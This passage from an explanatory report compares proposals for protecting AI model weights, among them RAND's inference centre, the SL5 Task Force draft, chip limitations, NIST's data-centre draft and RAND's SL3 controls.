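|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Gabriel | Monitoring, then advisory | Read-only permission | In use at two gas plants |
| CISA and partners | Monitoring and advisory, with limited use of control | Left to the plant | Voluntary guidance |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Advisory, with programs among the readers | An air gap around the network and a hardware rate limit on each enclave | Specified in a preliminary draft |
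| RAND's inference centre | Advisory | Data diodes and separate partitions | Proposed, with detailed design and prototypes still to come |

The SL5 Task Force hopes that companies will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The contributors include Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, although according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement.

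RAND believes companies could now build its inference centres with proven technology. Others expect parts of SL5 to take longer. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor to keep the model's memory private, and that commercial chipmakers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. The researchers also know of no current chip that prevents an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

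*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. It also lists an inference-only chip that has yet to be built. The chip would run only a short list of operations, with no general-purpose commands that could copy the weights. This design applies the idea of enumerated output to a processor's instructions.

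These views may be compatible. RAND's centre runs fixed software for one purpose and keeps nearly everyone out of the building, so it may manage with ordinary chips where a busy research lab could not. RAND still calls for prototypes, so no one should rely heavily on its claim that the technology is ready until there is a working example.

Official guidance for data centres is at an earlier stage than guidance for plants. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) appeared in July as an initial public draft with basic recommendations. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says the draft is voluntary for private companies and open for comment until 25 September, but that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts.

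RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) offers a more modest option for companies that want protection sooner. It lists 262 controls that a company could introduce step by step within six to 12 months. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so the billion-dollar attacker in the SL5 draft would probably get past them.
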